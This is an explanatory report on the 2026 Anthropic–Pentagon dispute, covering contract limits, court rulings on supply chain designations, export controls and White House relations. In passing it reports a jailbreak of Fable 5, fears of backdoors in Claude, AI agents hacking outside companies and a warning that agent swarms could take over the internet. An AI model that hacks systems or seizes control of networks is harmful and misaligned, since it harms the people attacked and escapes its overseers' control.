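OpenAI's wording on weapons is clearly weaker than what Anthropic wanted, which was a ban that did not depend on the law. OpenAI's clause forbids only what other rules already forbid, and one of those rules is the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

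OpenAI answered that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines that claim. The published contract text supports it only in part. The sentence on testing cites a Pentagon directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but the sentence on human control gives no date. Providing its models only through the cloud may be a better protection than the contract's wording, because OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself.

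The surveillance terms changed within days. The February text relied on existing law, which Anthropic considered inadequate. The March 2 addition forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially bought data. Amodei had cited government purchases of such data as his main example of legal but dangerous surveillance. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

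The new wording is still open to dispute, because "intentionally" and "deliberate" may excuse surveillance that officials call incidental, and the clause begins by tying itself to applicable laws. But if buying Americans' location records is lawful, the Pentagon had accepted a restriction on a lawful use from OpenAI while punishing Anthropic for the same kind of restriction. Officials could reply that they had only put in writing a ban on a practice they already considered illegal.

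The difference in technical control between Anthropic and OpenAI is even odder. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might alter Claude during a military operation, although the company had no access to the deployed model. OpenAI says it kept the ability to run and update filters on the Pentagon's use of its models. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more or considered a cloud service less risky. Either way, it did not object to a supplier's technical control in itself.

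Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* noted that critics asked why the Pentagon would agree to terms it had just refused Anthropic. Part of the answer is that the first version of OpenAI's deal did not contain the same terms. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach a deal. It opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and asked the Pentagon to offer the same contract to every lab. In a message to staff that leaked on March 4, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He apologized for the tone the next day.

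### Should a supplier be able to forbid lawful uses?

The Pentagon's main argument was that the unelected head of a software company should not decide how the military uses AI. It said that authority belonged to the elected president, to Congress, which writes the laws, and to the commanders who answer to both. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. If every supplier could add its own moral rules to the law, soldiers would have to know which company's software they were using before they knew what they could do with it.

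Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon on December 4 that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of the two limits. A commander could hardly wait for an answer while missiles were in the air.

But the call was a way to get an exception, and a limit without exceptions would have been stricter. Anthropic also said it had proposed contract language disclaiming any role in operational decisions. Its limits named two kinds of use in advance, and the Pentagon could have bought another model for those. This reply is weaker if Claude was the only frontier model on classified systems, because the Pentagon could not have replaced it overnight. A contractual promise would then still have bound an honest commander, even though Anthropic had no switch to turn Claude off.

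The Pentagon's second argument was that the law already forbids what Anthropic feared. According to OpenAI, officials said they considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Amodei answered that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each purchase reveals little about a person, but AI can combine many into a picture of someone's whole life, for millions of people. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

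Fixing the law is Congress's job, and a private usage policy is a poor substitute because it covers only one company's product. A defender of the Pentagon could raise both points, but neither obliges Anthropic to help in the meantime. OpenAI's March 2 clause also suggests that the Pentagon could accept a limit on bought data.

The disagreement over weapons was mostly about reliability. Amodei thought that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, "may prove critical" to national defence one day. But he considered current models too unreliable and said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve them. The Pentagon can answer that it routinely tests weapons and that the 2023 directive requires rigorous testing before deployment, but Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails.

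If the Pentagon's tests are good, Anthropic's limit does little to hold the Pentagon back today, because no weapon run by Claude would pass them. That would change once such a weapon worked and Anthropic still refused. As far as Anthropic knew, neither limit had ever affected a mission. The dispute was therefore mainly over who would decide on future uses, which helps explain why neither side gave way.

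Michael's memo also described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use during a military operation. *The Wall Street Journal*, cited in Syracuse Law Review's *When AI Ethics Collide with National Security*, had reported in February that the Pentagon used Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Judge Lin did not name the operation the executive had questioned. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

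### Terms or politics?

The dispute began over contract terms. Hegseth's strategy imposed the same language on every supplier, and on February 24 he told Anthropic it could avoid punishment by accepting that language. Michael was still exchanging drafts after the designation. OpenAI got a contract even though it said it held the same two limits, so holding those views was not enough to get a company blacklisted.

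The officials' public statements were much more political. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth promised soldiers a "more patriotic service" and attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that Krishnan had already linked to the company in 2025. Neither man cited a biased answer from Claude, and "woke" had become a label for a company that wouldn't sell on the government's terms.

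Michael wrote in an internal memo that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, rose again when it claimed an approval role, and worsened when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers later argued that the Pentagon would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly. Lin rejected that argument in August, when she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech.

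In his leaked message, Amodei told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its limits. This was one party's guess about the other's motives, and Amodei later said that the message did not reflect his considered views. Democrats also took sides. Coons (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds defence, called the two limits "commonsense policies" in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*.

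No other case separates the two explanations cleanly. Anthropic was the developer that refused the term, and it had also spent a year opposing White House policy. A company friendly to Trump that refused the same term would be a better test. Still, a disagreement over military uses can explain why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power plants, turned down a request the day after Trump's post to use Claude.

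## Can the government lawfully punish a supplier over its safety restrictions?

An agency may stop buying from a supplier because it dislikes the supplier's safety restrictions, but officials may not punish the supplier for defending those restrictions in public. Two federal courts applied these rules to Anthropic in 2026 and reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had excluded Claude over a contract term.

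The courts were reviewing different supply chain risk designations, so one was blocked while the other remained in effect. In late November, the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own work, but civilian agencies could buy it.

### Limits on the government as a buyer

The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, but three Supreme Court decisions limit what it can do to a supplier whose views it dislikes.

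In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for speech on matters of public concern. Keen Umbehr, who hauled trash in Wabaunsee County, Kansas, often criticized the county's commissioners, who then ended his contract. Whether a contractor's speech is protected depends on a test called Pickering balancing, in which judges weigh the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services well.

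The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions stops the government from making a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it could refuse the benefit entirely. Congress once required groups that received HIV/AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (AOSI, 2013), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement. It held that Congress could decide what its money paid for but could not use it to control what a group said outside the funded programme.

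The Pentagon's all-lawful-uses term looks acceptable under AOSI because it concerns how the Pentagon uses a product it pays for. A contract that required Anthropic's executives to stop calling for AI regulation would almost certainly fail.

The third case, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), concerned pressure on other companies. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, allegedly pressed insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce third parties into punishing a speaker on the government's behalf. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic raises the same concern.

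A usage restriction is less clearly speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing to permit mass surveillance or autonomous weapons is not speech, but that a retaliation claim could still succeed if officials wanted to punish more than the refusal. Free-speech groups went further in their *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), arguing that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about a model's design and safeguards. Lin did not need to decide whether the restrictions themselves were speech, because Anthropic had also defended them in essays, interviews and meetings.

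### How a retaliation claim works

A company claiming First Amendment retaliation must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took action harmful enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a cause of that action.

In the invented example of Larkfield, a chatbot supplier's federal contract lapsed after its chief executive urged senators to require licenses for powerful models. The First Amendment protects the testimony because it concerned public policy. Losing a contract would make most companies hesitate to testify again. To show that the testimony led to the loss, Larkfield points out that the agency dropped it nine days after the hearing and that a White House official had called the executive a "doomer" in between.

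In Lin's court, that could be enough to shift the burden to the agency, which would then have to prove that it would have dropped Larkfield anyway, not just that it could have. If the agency's files contain a memo from two months before the hearing that recommends a rival charging 30% less, the agency should win, even if its officials were delighted to see Larkfield go. Larkfield should win if the files contain only emails complaining about the testimony.

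Anthropic's case is harder than this example because the company refused a contract term and criticized the government at the same time. Much of the litigation is about separating the two.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth signed both designations on March 3 and relied largely on Michael's memo for each. One rests on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a 2010 military procurement law, and the other on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief for Anthropic, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 law, which is why there are two lawsuits.

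| | § 3252 (2010) | § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Other findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
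| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Reach in this case | National security systems | Anthropic's supply to the Pentagon, including through contractors |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Lin ruled it unlawful | The panel upheld it |

The 2018 law's definition was easier for the Pentagon to meet because it covers a risk from anyone, while the 2010 law requires an adversary. The 2018 law also says "manipulate", which is milder than the 2010 law's "subvert". However, the 2018 law normally gives the supplier a chance to answer before the government acts. Hegseth avoided that step by declaring the matter urgent.

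### Lin's injunction and judgment

On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay.

In August, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided most of the case for Anthropic without a trial, because the two sides agreed on the important facts. The government had argued that statements connected to a contract negotiation are not protected speech. Lin answered in the judgment that negotiations can raise questions of great public concern, and that limits on the government's use of AI are one of them.

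On causation, she relied on officials' own words, including the complaints in Michael's memo about Anthropic's conduct in the press. She also noted that Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before officials had prepared the formal findings. In her view, this made little sense except as a way to make an example of a critic.

The government replied that Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years and was not punished until it refused the contract term. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, but no one at the Pentagon recorded a concern about trust until after the dispute became public. Second, the government's lawyers had written that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of" the Pentagon's contractual rights. If officials really feared that, signing the contract would not have removed the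 danger.

Lin did not think Pickering balancing applied, because the government had acted as more than a buyer. Ordering thousands of companies to boycott a supplier regulates the market, whereas an agency that ends a contract is only managing its own purchases. She added that the government would lose even under that test, since a hypothetical risk to military systems could not justify a ban at agencies with no security role.

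At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer declined to answer yes or no. Lin thought Supreme Court precedent had already settled the question.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment guarantees before the government takes away certain legal interests. Officials had damaged the company's reputation and removed its right to compete for federal work without first showing it the evidence. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". That court held that the government must normally show such a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before applying the label.

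An earlier hearing might have changed the outcome for Anthropic. In a sworn declaration on March 17, Michael repeated his warning that the company could interfere with Claude during a military operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic did not have the access to interfere in this way. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, although the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it.

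Lin's findings on § 3252 do not depend on the First Amendment. She read "adversary" and "sabotage" in the statute as aimed at covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found procedural faults. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, whose job was research and engineering, wrote it while negotiating the contract. Hegseth's notices to Congress omitted the required discussion of less intrusive measures.

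Anthropic entirely lost its claim that Trump lacked any authority to order agencies to stop using Claude, because Lin thought the company had done too little to show this. A narrower claim failed against five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because they had taken only interim steps. But Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction, and she refused the government's request to delay it for seven days.

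### The D.C. Circuit's two rulings

The D.C. Circuit first considered the § 4713 designation in April, when Anthropic asked it to suspend the measure while the case continued. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao unanimously refused in the court's *Order* (2026), without deciding whether the designation was legal. They weighed the harm to Anthropic, which they described as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", against the burden of forcing the military to keep an unwanted supplier during an armed conflict.

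This order conflicts with Lin's March injunction less than it seems to. Lin had blocked a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, while the appeals judges were considering only a measure about the Pentagon's own supplies. They also thought Anthropic had raised substantial challenges, and they agreed to hear the case quickly. Among other questions, they asked whether Anthropic could affect how its models worked before or after delivery.

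In September, Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Rao. They held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Much of the ruling depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the law targets hostile countries and other bad actors, so a supplier needs a bad motive to count as a risk. The majority relied instead on ordinary definitions, under which to manipulate a product could simply mean to arrange or control it skilfully, and to "deny" its use could mean to decline to allow it. It judged the risk by "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Under the ruling, a developer that trains limits into its model can therefore be a supply chain risk, even if it acts openly and means well.

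*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank that filed a brief for the government, makes a practical case for this reading. It argues that a vendor can endanger an operation by withholding or altering technology without intending sabotage. A soldier whose software refuses a command faces the same danger whatever the developer's motive. The wording also helps the government, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs and wrote "any person" where the older law has "adversary".

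Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive, intentionally subversive acts. A general phrase at the end of a list often takes its meaning from the words before it, and this list begins with sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the record of Congress's deliberations also contradicts the majority's dictionary-based reading.

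Henderson also objected to the consequences of the majority's reading. Suppose Denholm, the invented aircraft-parts maker, sells the Pentagon maintenance software that is licensed for 500 computers and will not run on a 501st. Denholm has designed its product to block a use, which seems to fit the majority's definitions. Hegseth would still have to find that excluding Denholm was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would work. But those findings protect suppliers only if judges examine them closely, and the majority called for "more deference" on security questions. A definition of supply chain risk that covers an ordinary software licence is probably broader than Congress intended.

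### Did Anthropic's speech cause the designation?

The majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that exclusion was a serious harm, but disagreed with her about what caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes their reasoning. The Pentagon gave Anthropic its July 2025 award despite years of public advocacy, and it kept negotiating after Amodei's January 2026 essay. It acted only when Anthropic finally refused the term. The majority wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual" and that heated language in a social media post is seldom a good guide to whether an official acted legally.

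Henderson did not address the First Amendment claim, since she would have struck down the designation on the statute alone.

The majority's timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the punishment. Hegseth's February ultimatum concerned only the contract term. But a dispute over that term doesn't easily explain Michael's complaints about the press, and it explains the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own systems much better than it explains the ban at civilian agencies.

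The two courts may therefore both be roughly right about the broadest and narrowest measures. But Hegseth signed the two designations on the same day for largely the same reasons, so at most one court can be right about why he signed them.

The difference between the statutes also affected the free-speech question. Under § 3252, the government had to portray Anthropic as a possible saboteur, and it had little evidence of hostility besides the company's own statements, so Anthropic's speech became central to the case. Under the majority's reading of § 4713, the Pentagon didn't need to show hostility, because Anthropic's refusal and its ability to build limits into Claude were enough. The judges could therefore accept the designation without relying on the company's criticism.

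Even if other judges adopted the majority's view of cause, Anthropic would still have to qualify as an adversary for the § 3252 designation to be lawful, and the procedural faults that Lin found would remain.

### Where the cases stand

In September, the Pentagon said that the supply chain label still applied. That was true of the § 4713 designation, which no court had suspended, but Lin had ruled the other designation unlawful. The § 4713 designation bars a contractor like Denholm from including a Claude-based product in a Pentagon contract. Denholm can keep its Claude chatbot for airlines, because the D.C. Circuit noted in April that the Pentagon had not restricted contractors' work for other customers.

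On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's judgment. The Pentagon declined to comment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* described the company's concern that US firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

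As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. That is a small sample, and appeals courts refuse most requests for rehearing. But the disagreement among the judges does not follow party lines neatly, which may help Anthropic. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*), while President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

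A decision to rehear the case would normally cancel the panel's judgment but would not by itself lift the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

Appeals in the California case, including any appeal of Lin's August judgment, go to the Ninth Circuit. At both sides' request, that court had put the government's appeal of the March injunction on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take up the issue.

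### The orders against law firms

A year earlier, in spring 2025, Trump had signed orders imposing similar measures on several law firms whose clients, lawyers or causes he disliked. One was Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. He directed agencies to suspend the lawyers' security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and make government contractors disclose any business with the firms.

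Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued over Trump's orders against them, and each won before a different district judge in Washington in May and June 2025. The four judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, all held that the orders violated the First Amendment. The government appealed to the D.C. Circuit. Nine other firms, including Paul Weiss, made deals with Trump and promised a total of about $940 million in free legal work. Trump withdrew his order against Paul Weiss.

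Like Hegseth's announcement, the orders threatened the firms' relationships with private clients, which is legally risky under *Vullo*. The orders also punished a firm across the whole government, rather than ending one contract that had gone wrong. The rulings therefore support Lin's view of the broadest measures against Anthropic.

The law firm rulings help Anthropic less against the § 4713 designation. No agency had been negotiating a disputed term with Perkins Coie, and Trump's order openly cited the firm's past work as a reason to punish it, so its lawyers did not have to separate a business disagreement from a political one. With Anthropic, the government could point to a term that the Pentagon had demanded from every AI supplier, and that persuaded Judges Katsas and Rao.

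### Could anyone challenge the "woke AI" order?

The "woke AI" order sets conditions on what a model says, so it looks more like regulation of speech than the Pentagon's contract term does. A vendor could argue that the order favours one political viewpoint because it singles out DEI.

The government would answer that it is buying a product and may decide what its own chatbots tell the public. It would probably cite *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring officials to consider "decency and respect" when awarding arts grants. The Court accepted vaguer wording in a funding law than it would in a criminal law. But it warned that the case would be different if officials used such criteria to penalize disfavoured views.

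AOSI would help a vendor only if the order reached beyond what the agency was buying. By its terms the order does not, since a vendor may sell any model to private customers. But a developer may train one model for all its customers, and a federal rule about training would then also shape the model that schools and newspapers use. A developer that can supply a separate government version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, would find this argument harder to make.

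Anyone who sues must also have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the order caused and a court could remedy. A vendor that lost a contract or received a bill for removing its model would easily qualify. A bidder that an agency rejected for political bias probably would too. A free-speech claim by a bidder with no existing contract is less certain, because the Supreme Court left that question open in *Umbehr*.

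A vendor might instead claim that it had changed its model to stay eligible. It would have to show a credible threat of enforcement, which became harder after GSA cut most of the neutrality language from its contract clause. A company that only had to provide a model card and an email address for complaints would have little injury to show.

Ordinary users would have even more trouble. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts could not sue, because they could not show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible. A user who thought ChatGPT had moved to the right would face the same difficulty, especially because OpenAI had its own commercial reasons to seek neutrality.

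Groups that want stricter enforcement, such as Public Citizen, which asked the government to drop Grok, cannot rely on the order in court either. By its own terms, it creates no rights that anyone can enforce there.

The most promising lawsuit would therefore challenge a particular decision rather than the order as a whole. Suppose an agency terminates Larkfield's contract because Larkfield's chatbot leans slightly left, but keeps its contract with a rival whose chatbot leans further right on the same test. Larkfield would have a clear injury and a direct comparison. If an official had also complained about the testimony of Larkfield's executive, the company could add a retaliation claim.

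## Why did relations between the White House and Anthropic warm and cool in 2026?

Relations between the administration and Anthropic changed direction several times in 2026, because officials found its technology both useful and alarming, and no single office set policy towards the company. The Pentagon ordered Claude off its systems in March and was still removing it in late September. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's best models in June and cleared them eighteen days later. In September, Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow AI development and then hosted him for dinner.

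### Mythos and the spring contacts

In April, weeks after Judge Lin's first injunction, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said models of this class were too good at hacking software to release safely to the public, so it gave access to selected companies instead.

Officials had argued with Anthropic in February about what the Pentagon could do with Claude. They now had a different reason to talk to the company, because they had to consider what an attacker could do to American banks with Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department had dropped Claude in March on Trump's orders, led the administration's response to the model. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, attributed Bessent's role largely to the threat such attacks posed to the financial system.

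Curi and Caputo (2026) report in Axios that some officials put aside their complaints about the company that month. But when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it. One senior official explained that "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. National security agencies also became more uneasy as Anthropic let more companies use Mythos.

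### The June export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, soon found a jailbreak (a way to get a model past its safeguards) and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. According to Nolan, Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

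The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, and Secretary Howard Lutnick then imposed export controls that banned foreign nationals from using the models. The government had never before limited the release of a frontier model.

The controls relied on the concept of a "deemed export", under which giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. Suppose a Canadian engineer at Larkfield, the invented chatbot supplier, opens Fable at her desk in Ohio. That counts as an export to Canada. To comply, Anthropic would have had to determine the nationality of everyone who used the models, including its customers' staff. The company treated the order as a ban and withdrew the models.

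The government had a security reason for the controls. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release without safeguards, and the jailbreak came from an investor with a financial interest in protecting the company's value. Security alone makes it harder to explain how officials acted. Someone close to Anthropic told Fortune that the company had received no earlier warning, and officials applied the controls only to Anthropic, although Jassy had raised concerns about the whole industry. The Pentagon dispute had already made Trump's technology officials more hostile to the company. They would probably have given a company they were on better terms with more than 90 minutes, though the result might have been the same.

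Commerce lifted the export controls on June 30 after a national security review in which Anthropic cooperated (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). That officials so quickly gave up a powerful means of hurting the company suggests that hurting it was not their main aim.

Neither side treated this as a general settlement. On August 4, Anthropic made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) describes the appointment as coming amid continuing fights over the blacklist and export controls.

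In early September, Lutnick made comments about Anthropic that seemed to conflict with the blacklist. A day later, Emil Michael posted on X that the company was still a supply chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.

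### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. He warned that without a slowdown, AI could within six to twelve months be capable of leading a swarm of agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that could take over the entire internet, according to ABC News' *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (2026).

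After several episodes in which AI agents hacked outside companies, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported slowing down. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

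A developer that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals that don't. But if competitors agree to hold back their products, they may break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements that restrict competition. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, according to the Associated Press. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

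A waiver would have helped all the developers, so it was a poor tool for rewarding or punishing Anthropic. It would also have committed the administration to helping with a policy that Trump opposed. He rejected a slowdown in several social media posts, one of which named Amodei. He later said that the United States could not "stifle" AI and was "leading by a lot".

Either side could use a large American lead to support its case. If China is far behind, American companies have time to spend some months on safety. Trump could answer that the lead exists because nobody paused, and that a pause by American companies would not bind Chinese ones. The case for Amodei's proposal depends on whether the danger is as close as he thinks, since a six-month delay would be well worth it to avoid losing control of the internet but hard to justify if that was not going to happen.

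### The campaign against "doomers" and effective altruism

Trump's allies attacked Amodei personally. In the week of September 21, a memo circulated in the White House that criticized effective altruism, the movement that Hegseth and others had already linked to Anthropic. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. The memo accused the movement of building an "AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animal welfare.

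The adviser named Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network. He also named Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy devoted to AI safety. Amodei has said he is not a member, and his sister told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. The family and donor ties are real, but much of the memo relied on guilt by association. Curi and Caputo found that it listed veganism, abortion and civil rights for digital minds as objectionable causes without directly tying any of them to Amodei.

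Trump's supporters were not the only people who disliked effective altruism. A Democratic donor with an investment in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous. But the choice of Amodei as a target was political. The memo's author concentrated on him even though Altman and Musk had also called for a slower pace. Sources told Axios that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics as well as his focus on safety.

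This is some evidence that officials' allies punished Amodei more for who he was than for what he said. It is not conclusive, because he was the best-known advocate of a slowdown and had already fought the Pentagon. No one lost a contract because of the memo, which was meant to influence Trump. He did not do what its author presumably wanted.

### The dinner of September 27

In the same week, Altman, Google's Sundar Pichai and other technology executives attended a state dinner with Trump, which Amodei missed because of a scheduling conflict. Trump then personally invited Amodei to a private dinner, according to a source quoted in a second *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). It would be their first one-on-one meeting.

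Shortly before the dinner, Amodei's opponents tried to influence Trump by sending the White House another brief. Curi (2026) reviewed the brief and reported on it in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*. Its origin was unclear, but a source familiar with the White House said it was meant for Trump. The writers imitated Trump's style. They accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and presented his refusal of the Pentagon's terms as proof that he did not trust the president. They also mocked him for claiming that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs "as soon as this year". In May 2025, Amodei had said it could take up to five years.

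The brief turned a disagreement about contract terms into a test of personal loyalty. If the president sees the refusal as an insult, he has less reason to care how a compromise is worded.

Trump had dinner with Amodei that Sunday night anyway, two days after the D.C. Circuit had upheld one of the Pentagon's designations. Hours earlier, he had told reporters that they would discuss the proposed slowdown and that he was for "Let's go and let's win" (Constantin, 2026, *Let's go and let's win*). The invitation followed a missed state dinner, and Trump was already planning to gather the industry's leaders on Tuesday, so the dinner was not necessarily a generous gesture prompted by the court victory. One source told Axios that the White House was "trying to get everyone seated at the table".

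### The accord and the months after it

Amodei was at the White House again on September 29, when six companies signed the safety accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson had urged the meeting for weeks. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), he said consensus in Congress had been "elusive". He also mentioned "consequences" for companies that fell short, but Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that enforcement remained an open question.

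Trump and Amodei could each accept the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", which creates little legal risk for the companies, and it did not require anyone to slow down. The text allowed for future "laws or regulations", so Amodei could sign without abandoning his case for binding rules. He told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, and Basu thought he was treating the matter as finished. Johnson promised to keep "steady hands" on the issue but offered no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

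Anthropic spent the autumn broadening its political connections. It appointed at least two former Trump administration officials that year, one of them to its board, according to the Chinese financial news report *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (财联社, 2026). OpenAI was also recruiting from the administration. In October, Anthropic began a "presidential engagement" effort to advise candidates of both parties on AI before the 2028 election, according to *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026).

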